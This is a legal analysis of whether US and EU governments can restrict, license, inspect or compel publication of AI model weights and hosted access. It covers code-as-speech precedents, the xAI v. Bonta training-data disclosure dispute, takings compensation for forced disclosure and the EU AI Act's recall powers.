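In the 1990s the US government controlled strong encryption as if it were a weapon, and anyone who wanted to post an encryption program online needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written a program called Snuffle as a graduate student, sued because he wanted to publish it and discuss it with colleagues. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for him in 1999, two to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to state their ideas exactly and let others check them. It struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no proper review in court. The full court withdrew the opinion a few months later to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules,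 and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he needed a licence to export a textbook chapter containing such code in electronic form, but not in print. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers communicate in it much as musicians do in scores. It sent the case back for a lower court to weigh the government's security reasons and never decided whether the rules were constitutional. By then the government mostly required only a notice from people who published such code.

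### A DVD program and a plastic gun

Film studios, not the government, sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, for posting DeCSS, a program that breaks the copy protection on DVDs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids distributing such tools. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech when one programmer shows it to another, but it upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or knowingly link to copies. It reasoned that the act applied to the program because of what it made a computer do, regardless of Corley's views on copyright. DeCSS remained easy to find on other websites despite the order.

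Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. In 2013 the State Department told it to take down the design of a single-shot plastic pistol, the Liberator, while officials worked out whether export law covered it. People had already downloaded the file about 100,000 times. The company complied, sued in 2015, and in 2018 reached a settlement that let it publish. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey then ordered the company to stop serving its residents, and later made it a crime to give anyone there, apart from licensed manufacturers, code that can program a printer to make a gun. For a few months Defense Distributed mailed the files to buyers on USB drives instead of posting them online. It went back online in 2020 and now screens out New Jersey residents who have no federal firearms licence.

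When the Commerce Department took over the export rules for these files in 2020, it wrote an exception that requires a licence for printer-ready files even if someone posts them publicly for free. It could try to write a similar exception for weights.

The Third Circuit dismissed the company's challenge to the New Jersey law on February 12, 2026. Krause (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that code can be speech but is not presumed to be. The person claiming protection must show that this particular use of the code communicates ideas. Judges should consider what kind of code it is, who is sending it to whom, and how and why the recipient will use it. Krause borrowed an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though doing so is a very good way to teach someone bank robbery.

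The panel didn't decide whether gun files are speech, because the company's complaint had listed file types without explaining what the files did or expressed, and the company had turned down a chance to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) treated the ruling as improving technology companies' chances, since the court accepted that some code is speech. But for a company publishing a finished product, the ruling is worse than *Junger*, which protected all source code.

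In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) asks whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The state filed its opposition on November 25, and as of December 2 the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case. A request for a response usually means that at least one justice is interested, but four must vote to hear a case.

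### Three laws against the same model

Suppose a small laboratory in Pittsburgh, where Third Circuit rulings are binding, plans to post the weights of a model that can break into power stations' control systems. Whether the government could stop the release would depend in large part on how Congress had written the law against it.

If Congress forbade anyone to publish a model that explains how to attack the power grid, a judge would probably call the law content-based, because it singles out information on one subject. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such laws, which means the government must show a compelling interest and a rule written narrowly to serve it. Few laws survive, but the Supreme Court upheld one in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). That law forbade Americans to train designated terrorist groups even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, and the government did not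 have to prove that an attack was imminent. Preventing blackouts is plainly a compelling interest, but a law that also covered a textbook on grid security would probably be too broad.

Congress might instead forbid the distribution of software that can carry out such an attack, whatever its maker wants to express, as the DVD and gun laws do. If the court found the weights purely functional, the laboratory would have no First Amendment argument. If it found them partly expressive, it would apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not burden much more speech than it needs to. Corley lost under that test. So did TikTok in January 2025, when the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law banning the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the law restricted speech. They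 accepted Congress's worry that China could collect data on 170 million American users, a worry unrelated to what those users posted.

*TikTok* is the government's most useful recent precedent because it shows how far the Court will defer to a security judgement about technology. But the justices were deferring to a statute that Congress had passed by large majorities, and a letter from a commerce secretary would get less deference.

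A licensing law would require a laboratory to get permission before posting any model above some threshold. Such a law can be unconstitutional even if officials never refuse anyone, because an official with no deadline and no clear standard can suppress a publication by not answering.

### The *Freedman* safeguards

The rules for licensing speech come from film censorship cases. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, was convicted of showing a film without submitting it to Maryland's censors, though the state conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). It held that a censor must, within a short and fixed time, either grant a licence or go to court, where the censor must prove that the film is not protected by the First Amendment. Until the judge rules, the censor may only preserve the status quo, and the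 judge must rule promptly. Other decisions require licensing laws to give officials definite standards.

The Court has since relaxed these demands for licences that do not depend on a speaker's message. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that the city did not need the *Freedman* procedures for its permits for large events in parks. Mark and Scher conclude that content-neutral schemes need no procedural safeguards, which goes slightly too far, since the *Thomas* Court still required adequate standards and effective review by a judge.

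Neither of the government's approaches in 2026 would pass the full *Freedman* test. The June export letter had no end date and left Anthropic to seek a licence or sue. The standards in the August framework are secret, so a developer that failed them could not tell a judge what was wrong with them. Both approaches dealt with hosted models, to which *Freedman* applies only if cutting off access restricts speech. If officials tried to license open weights in the same way, and a court thought weights were speech, it would very likely strike the scheme down. A licensing scheme would have a decent chance of surviving if it gave the agency 30 days to decide, published its threshold and required the agency to go to court before refusing a licence.

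### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein argued in a 2024 article for Lawfare that weights are not speech, because people use source code to express ideas to each other while weights only instruct machines. Mark and Scher agree. They argue that training algorithms are probably protected, because engineers discuss them and write them in readable languages such as Python, but nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one. They also rely on the claim that the *Bernstein* court denied protection to object code. Krause points out that the judges expressed no opinion on object code, because they had no evidence of how people use it expressively.

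Krause's own ruling supports them better. She compared functional code to aeronautical charts, which courts treat as products, more like a compass than a book. Most people who download a model want to run it and never look at its weights.

EFF, the digital-rights group that backed Bernstein's suit, opposes export controls on language models, arguing that code is speech. *Junger* and *Corley* both called for intermediate scrutiny, so a forum essay, *The Open Weight Paradox*, is wrong to state that courts have consistently protected code and apply strict scrutiny to bans on publishing it.

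The publisher's best argument uses Krause's test, which asks how people use the code. Researchers publish weights for other researchers, who probe them, alter them and report what they find. A laboratory that posts a small model with a paper so that others can check its results is doing something close to what Bernstein wanted to do, while a company that posts a model for customers to run is not. The same kind of file could therefore be speech in one case and a product in the other, which makes it harder to draft a statute. The Pittsburgh laboratory should tell the court who would study its model and what they would learn, the kind of detail that Defense Distributed left out.

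### Training choices and outputs

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social-media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, as a newspaper editor does. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies make similar choices when they pick training data, set a model's objectives and shape its guardrails. The lawyer Michel Paradis, also writing in Lawfare, thinks that, after *Moody*, courts should apply strict scrutiny to laws aimed at large language models.

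*Moody* supports the editorial argument less firmly than this suggests. The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether the laws were valid, and it did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person who hands the decisions to an AI is still making an expressive choice. A ban on publishing weights also leaves the developer free to train the model however it likes, so the editorial argument would be much stronger against an order to retrain a model, such as the one the Pentagon might have wanted for Claude.

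For outputs, Barthold relies mainly on the right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept the post office from delivering communist mail from abroad unless the recipient asked for it, although the foreign senders may have had no rights of their own. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) replies that a right to receive speech applies only when there is speech to receive, and that a model's answers aren't speech because the model intends nothing. Mark and Scher take a position in between, treating the model as a tool and its text as an amplified form of the user's speech.

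Courts have said little so far. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over a chatbot that her 14-year-old son had used heavily before his suicide. The company sought dismissal on free-speech grounds, but Judge Anne Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's words were speech. The parties later settled. In August 2025 another federal judge, John Mendez, struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material, because the people who make and post such videos are speaking. The tool theory fits both decisions, since a person who posts a fake video is expressing a message, while the replies a chatbot composes may not express anyone's message.

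### Licensing models and classifying research

Mark and Scher use this law to assess two policies, a licence for releasing models and a secrecy regime for AI research. They think courts would probably uphold licensing for both open weights and hosted access, even if models are speech. Under the major questions doctrine, Congress would have to create the licensing power expressly. It would also have to exempt the agency from many ordinary procedural requirements. By their count, getting clearance for a standard questionnaire for developers can take up to 208 days, and the agency would need clearance for a new one whenever its tests changed. These exemptions would make the courtroom safeguards more important, since the public would have less say in the rules.

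They are much more doubtful about classifying research. They argue that a scientific paper is one person explaining something to others, so an order against publishing it would be a classic prior restraint and would have to meet Stewart's test. The government could therefore more easily stop a laboratory from posting a model than from posting the paper that explains how to train it. They add that no precedent lets speculative risks justify such an order, and wrote in 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power. The government now has more evidence to show a judge, such as Claude Mythos Preview finding and exploiting flaws in major operating systems. But test results like these are evidence about a particular model, and much weaker evidence that a paper is dangerous.

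The study, since retitled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), is described on its own page as a starting point, but its general caution is widely shared. In comments to the Commerce Department, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) also warned that the government may need to tailor rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

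The government already imposes secrecy on some inventors without going to court. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defence agencies. If an agency head concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years. In recent years, roughly 6,000 orders have been in force at any one time.

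The Invention Secrecy Act applies even to inventions that the government neither paid for nor owns. In 1978, the National Security Agency's interest led to secrecy orders against George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, over an encryption device, and against a group led by Carl Nicolai in Seattle, over a voice scrambler. Both orders were lifted within months, after the inventors complained publicly. Inventors can also appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation, but they have to start the process themselves, whereas *Freedman v. Maryland* puts that burden on the government. Courts have never squarely decided whether the act is consistent with the First Amendment. Its defenders can argue that inventors choose to ask the state for a monopoly when they apply for a patent, but a secrecy order also stops them from publishing their own ideas.

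The act applies narrowly to AI. It could stop a company that applied to patent a new training method from disclosing it, but it wouldn't cover a developer that keeps its methods as trade secrets, because that developer never files an application. Patent applications would also rarely include model weights.

### Open weights and hosted access

Whether published weights or hosted access has the stronger speech claim depends on the case. A researcher who publishes weights for study has a better argument than a company selling hosted access, because the file itself is what the researcher is sharing with colleagues. For an ordinary chat model, the hosted service probably has the better argument, because its customers read essays, explanations and advice, which look far more like speech than a file of numbers. An order that shuts off a whole hosted model, as the June letter did in effect, therefore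 blocks a lot of harmless text to stop some dangerous code. No court has ruled on that argument, because Legion dropped its suit. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called for test cases on whether making, distributing and using advanced AI is protected expression, as quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

Under intermediate scrutiny, judges are more willing to uphold a law that leaves other ways to communicate. This helps the government defend a ban on open weights, because the developer can still let the public use the same model over the internet. The laboratory in Pittsburgh could reply that it can't afford the servers and that its colleagues need the weights themselves.

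AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which argues for permitting open models by default, accepts that they may be impossible to withdraw. An order could make American websites delete their copies and bar American companies from running the model, but copies abroad would survive, as copies of the Liberator and DeCSS did. Officials can wait for evidence of harm before restricting a hosted model, but with open weights they have to act before publication, when courts are most skeptical of restrictions and there is the least evidence of harm.

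Some administration officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. An American order can't stop a Chinese lab from posting its weights, so a ban would have to apply to the Americans who download or use them. They could argue under *Lamont* that they have a right to receive what foreigners publish, but a judge would first have to agree that receiving weights counts as receiving speech.

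## xAI v. Bonta: forced disclosure and compensation

Nobody has reported an American government ordering a private developer to publish its model's weights. The closest live dispute is over a much smaller demand, California's requirement that developers describe their training data. Elon Musk's xAI says this requirement takes its property without payment and forces it to speak.

### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

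Assembly Bill 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, whether paid or free. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve topics, which are listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The topics include who owns the data, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. Developers do not have to reveal weights, architecture or the full contents of their datasets, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*. The law exempts systems used only for security, aircraft or national defence, but has no exception for trade secrets, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

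xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a brief disclosure that, by its own account, gave away no secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, according to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources, size and cleaning of its datasets are trade secrets. A rival that learned what xAI trains on would go and get whatever it was missing. Customers would gain little, on this view, because they judge a model by how well it works. The company also argued that the law compels speech and is too vague to follow.

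Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had argued in generalities. It said that differences between companies' data matter, but did not allege that its own data were unique or distinctively cleaned, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). This is a fair criticism, since xAI could have asked the court to seal the details. On speech, Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, which is not enough for an injunction.

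xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, appealed. At the argument on November 18, a Ninth Circuit panel seemed sceptical of its case and brought up the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reports.

### From a summary to a whole model

An order to publish weights would raise the same claim as AB 2013, that a company's secret is property and a government that exposes it must pay. The company would lose more, however, because a rival would get the model itself, while a summary of training data might tell the rival only that xAI trained on court records.

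Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade-secret law is often the only protection developers have for their weights. Copyright requires a human author, which weights lack because a mathematical process produces them, and patents cover few of the improvements that make a model good. Unlike a patent, a trade secret loses its protection once it is published.

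Bernal's main objection would not help a government that demanded a developer's model weights. The developer could identify the weights as a specific file, show how much revenue they earn and describe how it protects them. So xAI could lose this case without much weakening a later developer's claim, unless the Ninth Circuit gives a broader reason, such as that AI companies should not expect to keep any secrets from the state.

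### Monsanto's pesticide data

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects trade secrets as property. To sell a pesticide, Monsanto had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health and safety research, which had cost the company more than $23 million. The EPA wanted to use such research when it evaluated rivals' applications, and to publish some of it. The Court held that the research was property because Missouri law recognised trade secrets, and that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to keep it loses the property.

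Whether the government had taken that property depended on when Monsanto had submitted it. Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not guarantee secrecy, so the company could not reasonably count on it. From then until September 1978, an applicant could mark data as a trade secret, and the statute barred the EPA from disclosing those data or using them for a rival without permission. The Court held that violating this guarantee could be a taking. After 1978, a new statute gave companies advance notice that others could use their data, with a period of exclusivity for some of it and payment for a limited time. If Monsanto did not accept those terms, it could choose not to sell the pesticide.

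The promise mattered because a takings claim depends partly on what the owner could reasonably expect when it spent the money. In the years in between, the government had told companies to expect secrecy.

Monsanto still could not stop the programme. The Court said a company with a good claim could sue the United States for money afterwards, which is usually a reason not to block a federal taking. A developer under a federal order to publish its weights might therefore be entitled to billions of dollars but unable to keep them secret. xAI has an easier route to an injunction because AB 2013 offers no way to claim payment.

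### Cigarettes, raisins and strawberry fields

Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish on health grounds. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck the law down. Musser describes it as the only case in which a court has invalidated a whole statute for taking trade secrets without compensation. The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroys all its value, which is automatically a taking. The other applied the usual balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and reached the same result.

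Two later Supreme Court cases made automatic takings easier to prove, though neither involved secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a federal marketing programme required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Court held that seizing goods is a taking just as seizing land is. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), California let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court called this a taking because the state had taken away the owners' right to keep people out.

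xAI relies heavily on *Cedar Point*, since keeping others out is the whole point of a trade secret. Musser thinks that the automatic rules, apart from the one on total loss of value, have little to do with trade secrets. Musser's caution seems right for a summary of training data, which looks like ordinary regulation. It is less convincing for weights, because an order to hand over a copy of a file is a good deal like an order to hand over raisins.

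### Three orders to the same developer

A government order to publish a model's weights would very probably be a taking. The weights would no longer be secret, so anyone could sell access to the model in competition with the developer. A court that required a total loss of value might hesitate to find a taking, because a well-known company would keep some customers. The court would then apply the *Penn Central* test, which would favour the developer in most cases.

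xAI argued that AB 2013 lacks even the "public use" that the Constitution requires, because its rivals gain most from it. That argument would probably fail against an order to publish weights as well. In *Monsanto*, the Court accepted that letting competitors use the data served the public by bringing products to market sooner. So the government could go ahead if it paid.

An order to supply hosted access at a set price is probably not a taking if the developer already sells the model to the public. The developer would keep the weights. Governments have long capped electricity prices and rents, and courts generally allow this when the company can cover its costs and earn a fair return.

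Drug makers recently lost similar cases. Novartis argued that Medicare's price negotiations force it to transfer drugs to others at prices the government dictates, but the Third Circuit rejected its challenge. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp. v. Secretary of HHS*, 2026), and turned away six such petitions that day (McKay, *High Court Spurns Pharma Challenges To IRA Drug Price Talks*, 2026). Lower courts have stressed that a company can leave Medicare. A developer ordered to serve everyone could escape only by withdrawing its model, so the drug cases help the government less here than they seem to.

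The developer's claim would be stronger if it had kept the model for internal deployment or a few chosen partners. Competition law rarely requires it to take on new customers, and an order to give outsiders access would resemble the access requirement in *Cedar Point*. Its claim would also be stronger if rivals could buy unlimited answers and train on them, because the service would then reveal the secret.

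A regulator's confidential inspection of a model is probably not a taking. The *Cedar Point* Court said that health and safety inspections will generally not be takings when they are a condition of a benefit such as a permit. The model also remains a trade secret if the inspectors keep it confidential. But if the government promised confidentiality and later published the weights, it would have to pay for them, as with the data submitted during the middle period in *Monsanto*. A regulator that kept its own copy to run as it pleased would also be doing much more than inspecting.

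### A model that cost $1 billion

A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion training a model and expects it to earn $4 billion, after running costs, over the two years before something better replaces it. That training cost is realistic for a very large run. A brief by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California in the xAI appeal, cites a 2024 forecast by the research group Epoch AI that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

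On launch day, the federal government orders the developer to publish the weights. Within a week, cloud companies are renting out the same model for little more than the cost of electricity and chips. The developer now expects to earn $0.5 billion, from customers who prefer to deal with the company that made the model.

The government offers the $1 billion that training cost, so that the developer is no worse off than if it had never built the model. The developer asks for the $3.5 billion it no longer expects to earn. Courts would normally set just compensation at fair market value instead, which is the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. A buyer would not pay the full $4 billion, because customers might not come and the money would arrive over two years. If a buyer would have paid $3 billion for the model before the order, and the published model is worth $0.5 billion to its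 maker, the government owes $2.5 billion.

So the market measure gives two and a half times the cost, but it can also give less than the cost. If the model had failed commercially and nobody would pay more than $0.2 billion for it, compensation would be limited to that amount, however much the developer had spent.

The government's best argument is that no sensible buyer would pay $3 billion for something it could make for $1 billion. If three rivals could each train an equally good model next month, the market price would fall towards the cost of training. The higher price depends on the developer's lead, the months in which nobody else has the model or the know-how to catch up. Lawyers would spend most of the trial arguing over how long that lead would have lasted.

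A similar argument has already arisen in pesticide regulation. The law that the Court reviewed in *Monsanto* sent disputes about payment to arbitration. In an early case, the arbitrators combined the two measures, awarding Stauffer Chemical half its testing costs plus a royalty on a competitor's sales.

| Order | What the developer keeps | Likely a taking? | Compensation in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
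| Publish the weights | A hosting business with no secret behind it | Yes | About $2.5 billion |
| Supply hosted access at a price that cuts expected earnings from $4 billion to $3 billion | The weights and the secret | Probably not, if the model is already on general sale | Probably nothing |
| Let a regulator inspect the model in confidence | Everything | No, unless the government later reveals or reuses it | Nothing |

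### Forcing a company to speak

xAI's First Amendment claim has come closer to succeeding than its property claim. The outcome depends heavily on which test the judges use.

The easiest test for a government to meet comes from *Zauderer* (1985), which concerned a lawyer whose advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they would owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services in its advertising, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to the state's purpose and not unduly burdensome.

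In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law that required licensed centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion to post a notice that the state offered free or cheap abortions. It refused because the notice described the state's services instead of the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court said that the notice failed even intermediate scrutiny, so it did not need to decide whether a stricter test applied. xAI nevertheless cites the case as an application of strict scrutiny.

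Bernal thought AB 2013 might well qualify for *Zauderer*, but he applied the intermediate test for commercial speech from *Central Hudson* (1980) because the Supreme Court has seldom applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He thought at least some consumers could probably learn something from the summaries. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI replied on appeal that the state had offered only "consumer curiosity", which Bernal had called insufficient.

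Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology compares the summaries to an ingredient label, and notes that xAI's lawyer readily compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing when arguing that the data was secret. The nonprofit urges the Ninth Circuit to apply a more relaxed test than Bernal did, as does a free-speech group's brief described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a ruling for strict scrutiny could endanger nearly any disclosure law, including those unrelated to AI.

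The label comparison helps California defend AB 2013, but it would not help a government that ordered a developer to publish weights, because weights are the product itself and not facts about it. If courts treat weights as speech, which is unsettled, *Zauderer* would be a poor fit for such an order and the government would face a harder test. If weights are not speech, the developer has only its property claim. A government that defends a ban on open weights by arguing that they are machinery, not speech, can use the same argument to defend an order to publish them.

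### Section 1498

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the federal government, and contractors working with its authorisation, can already use patented or copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner cannot stop the use and can only sue for compensation afterwards in the Court of Federal Claims.

The section covers patented inventions, copyrighted works and a few other registered rights, but not trade secrets. It might therefore apply to a developer's source code, which people write, but probably not to its weights. It also does not let the government obtain something it does not already have. Officials who wanted a model that exists only on Anthropic's servers would first need another law, such as the Defense Production Act, to make the company supply it. If the government took a developer's weights, the developer would rely on the Fifth Amendment and could sue for compensation in the same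 court under the Tucker Act.

Congress could add trade secrets to section 1498, but compensating owners afterward works less well for trade secrets than for patents. A patent holder whose invention the army uses still has the patent and can keep charging everyone else. A developer would be in the same position only if the government kept the weights secret.

### Conditions, notice and delay

A government can try to avoid paying large compensation by making disclosure a condition of some benefit. Musser suggests that a licensing law could omit any promise of secrecy for what developers submit, as the pesticide law did after 1978. Scholars disagree about how far governments can take this approach, since courts may object if a company must give up its property to get a permit.

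In *Horne*, the government argued that growers had accepted the raisin programme by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because selling ordinary produce is not a special benefit, and it distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that pesticides are dangerous and raisins are "a healthy snack". A model that can break into power stations is closer to the pesticide, so the government could probably require its developer to disclose test results as a condition of a licence to sell it. Requiring the developer to publish the weights would be much harder to justify as a condition, because publication would spread the danger that the licence exists to control.

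The second reply is about notice: owners have weaker claims when they created the secret already knowing they would have to reveal it. AB 2013 reaches back to 2022, which Sokhansanj thinks could strengthen a takings claim. xAI says it began developing its datasets in early 2023, months before anyone introduced the bill. That argument is good for Grok-1, its first model, but poor for Grok-4, which it released in July 2025, ten months after the bill became law. xAI also argues from a 2017 Supreme Court decision that a state cannot make every expectation unreasonable just by passing a statute.

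The Ninth Circuit has gone further against trade secret owners, upholding an Oregon law on drug prices by two votes to one, according to PYMNTS. The law requires companies to explain certain price rises to the state, which may publish trade secrets if it finds this to be in the public interest. According to Bloomberg Law's *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets* (2026), the industry's trade group says the judges wrongly held that companies in a highly regulated industry cannot expect their secrets to stay confidential.

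The group has asked the Supreme Court to review both that holding and the court's treatment of compelled speech. xAI filed a brief in the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* (2026). In June the justices asked the federal government for its views. Morgan (2026), writing for an advocacy group that opposes the Oregon law, says in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* that the Court hears 70 to 75% of such cases. If the Ninth Circuit's holding survives, AI developers could lose protection for their secrets as legislatures regulate the developers more.

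A law can also limit or delay disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety practices but lets them redact trade secrets. A legislature could likewise order developers to publish a model's weights only once the model is old. In the example, if the developer had already earned $3 billion by the end of the first year, a buyer might pay $0.8 billion for the model at that point, and the government could owe no more than that. The developer's loss might be larger if the old weights helped rivals work out how it built its current model.

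When a secret does come out, Musser recommends setting the payment by arbitration, which makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law, as the First Circuit did in *Reilly*. Governments can also argue that they owe nothing for property they take in an emergency, or that they have more leeway when protecting public health. These arguments support an order to disclose how a developer tests for safety much better than an order to publish the model, since it is hard to think of an emergency that publishing the weights would end.

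## European powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

In June 2026, American officials had to adapt export rules to take Fable 5 off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a law written for the purpose. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets it ask a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. By December 4, the Commission had only asked developers for information.

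In July 2026 the EU amended the 2024 Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly gave companies more time to meet the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The amendments left the Commission's main powers over models unchanged, but gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers, authority over some products that a developer builds on its own model.

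Those powers concern general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of the most capable ones must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this group. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed that threshold, but doesn't need permission to launch it.

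### From a question to a recall

The European Commission calls informal talks its "first tool of choice". If talks aren't enough, it can use the formal powers below.

| Step | What the Commission needs first | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | A stated legal basis, purpose and deadline | Documents and answers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Consultation with a board of member states, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate | Access to the model |
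| Measures (Article 93) | A finding that the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Compliance, mitigation, or restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | Intent or negligence, preliminary findings, and at least 21 days for the developer to reply | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Article 92* mentions access through the developer's ordinary interface and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the procedure, evaluators may get the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the evaluators do. Outside experts who do the testing must keep what they learn confidential, and a developer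 can object to one who is not independent. The regulation does not settle whether the Commission may take a copy of the weights or must examine them on the developer's systems.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request mitigation measures only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For a withdrawal or recall, which would hurt the developer far more, the article oddly requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. A developer would argue that the harsher power must need at least as much evidence as the milder one, and would have a good chance of winning because EU courts require burdens on companies to be proportionate.

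A "request" from the Commission is stronger than the word suggests, because *Article 101* allows the Commission to fine a developer that ignores it. OpenAI was at least formally free to refuse when the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6. Under Article 101, a company with €20 billion in worldwide sales could be fined up to €600 million. If it earned more than that from the model in Europe, it might be tempted to keep selling, though it would presumably face further fines. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and a developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the measure itself and suspend it in the meantime.

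The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can keep a model off the market. They are the nearest European equivalent to the June export letter, but they require at least a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

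A developer might challenge this power. The Act required the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and blocking a product looks like more than a procedural detail. The Commission could rely on *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases although the regulation did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to matter. The Commission's better argument seems to be that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, though Article 93 lets it request restrictions, while the interim power lets it order them.

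These powers do little about weights that a developer has already published. Developers of the most capable open models have the same safety duties as other developers, so the Commission could tell one to stop distributing its weights, but it could not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall, which appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), were written for AI systems and assume that the supplier can disable the product or get it back.

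### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Only models that were on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

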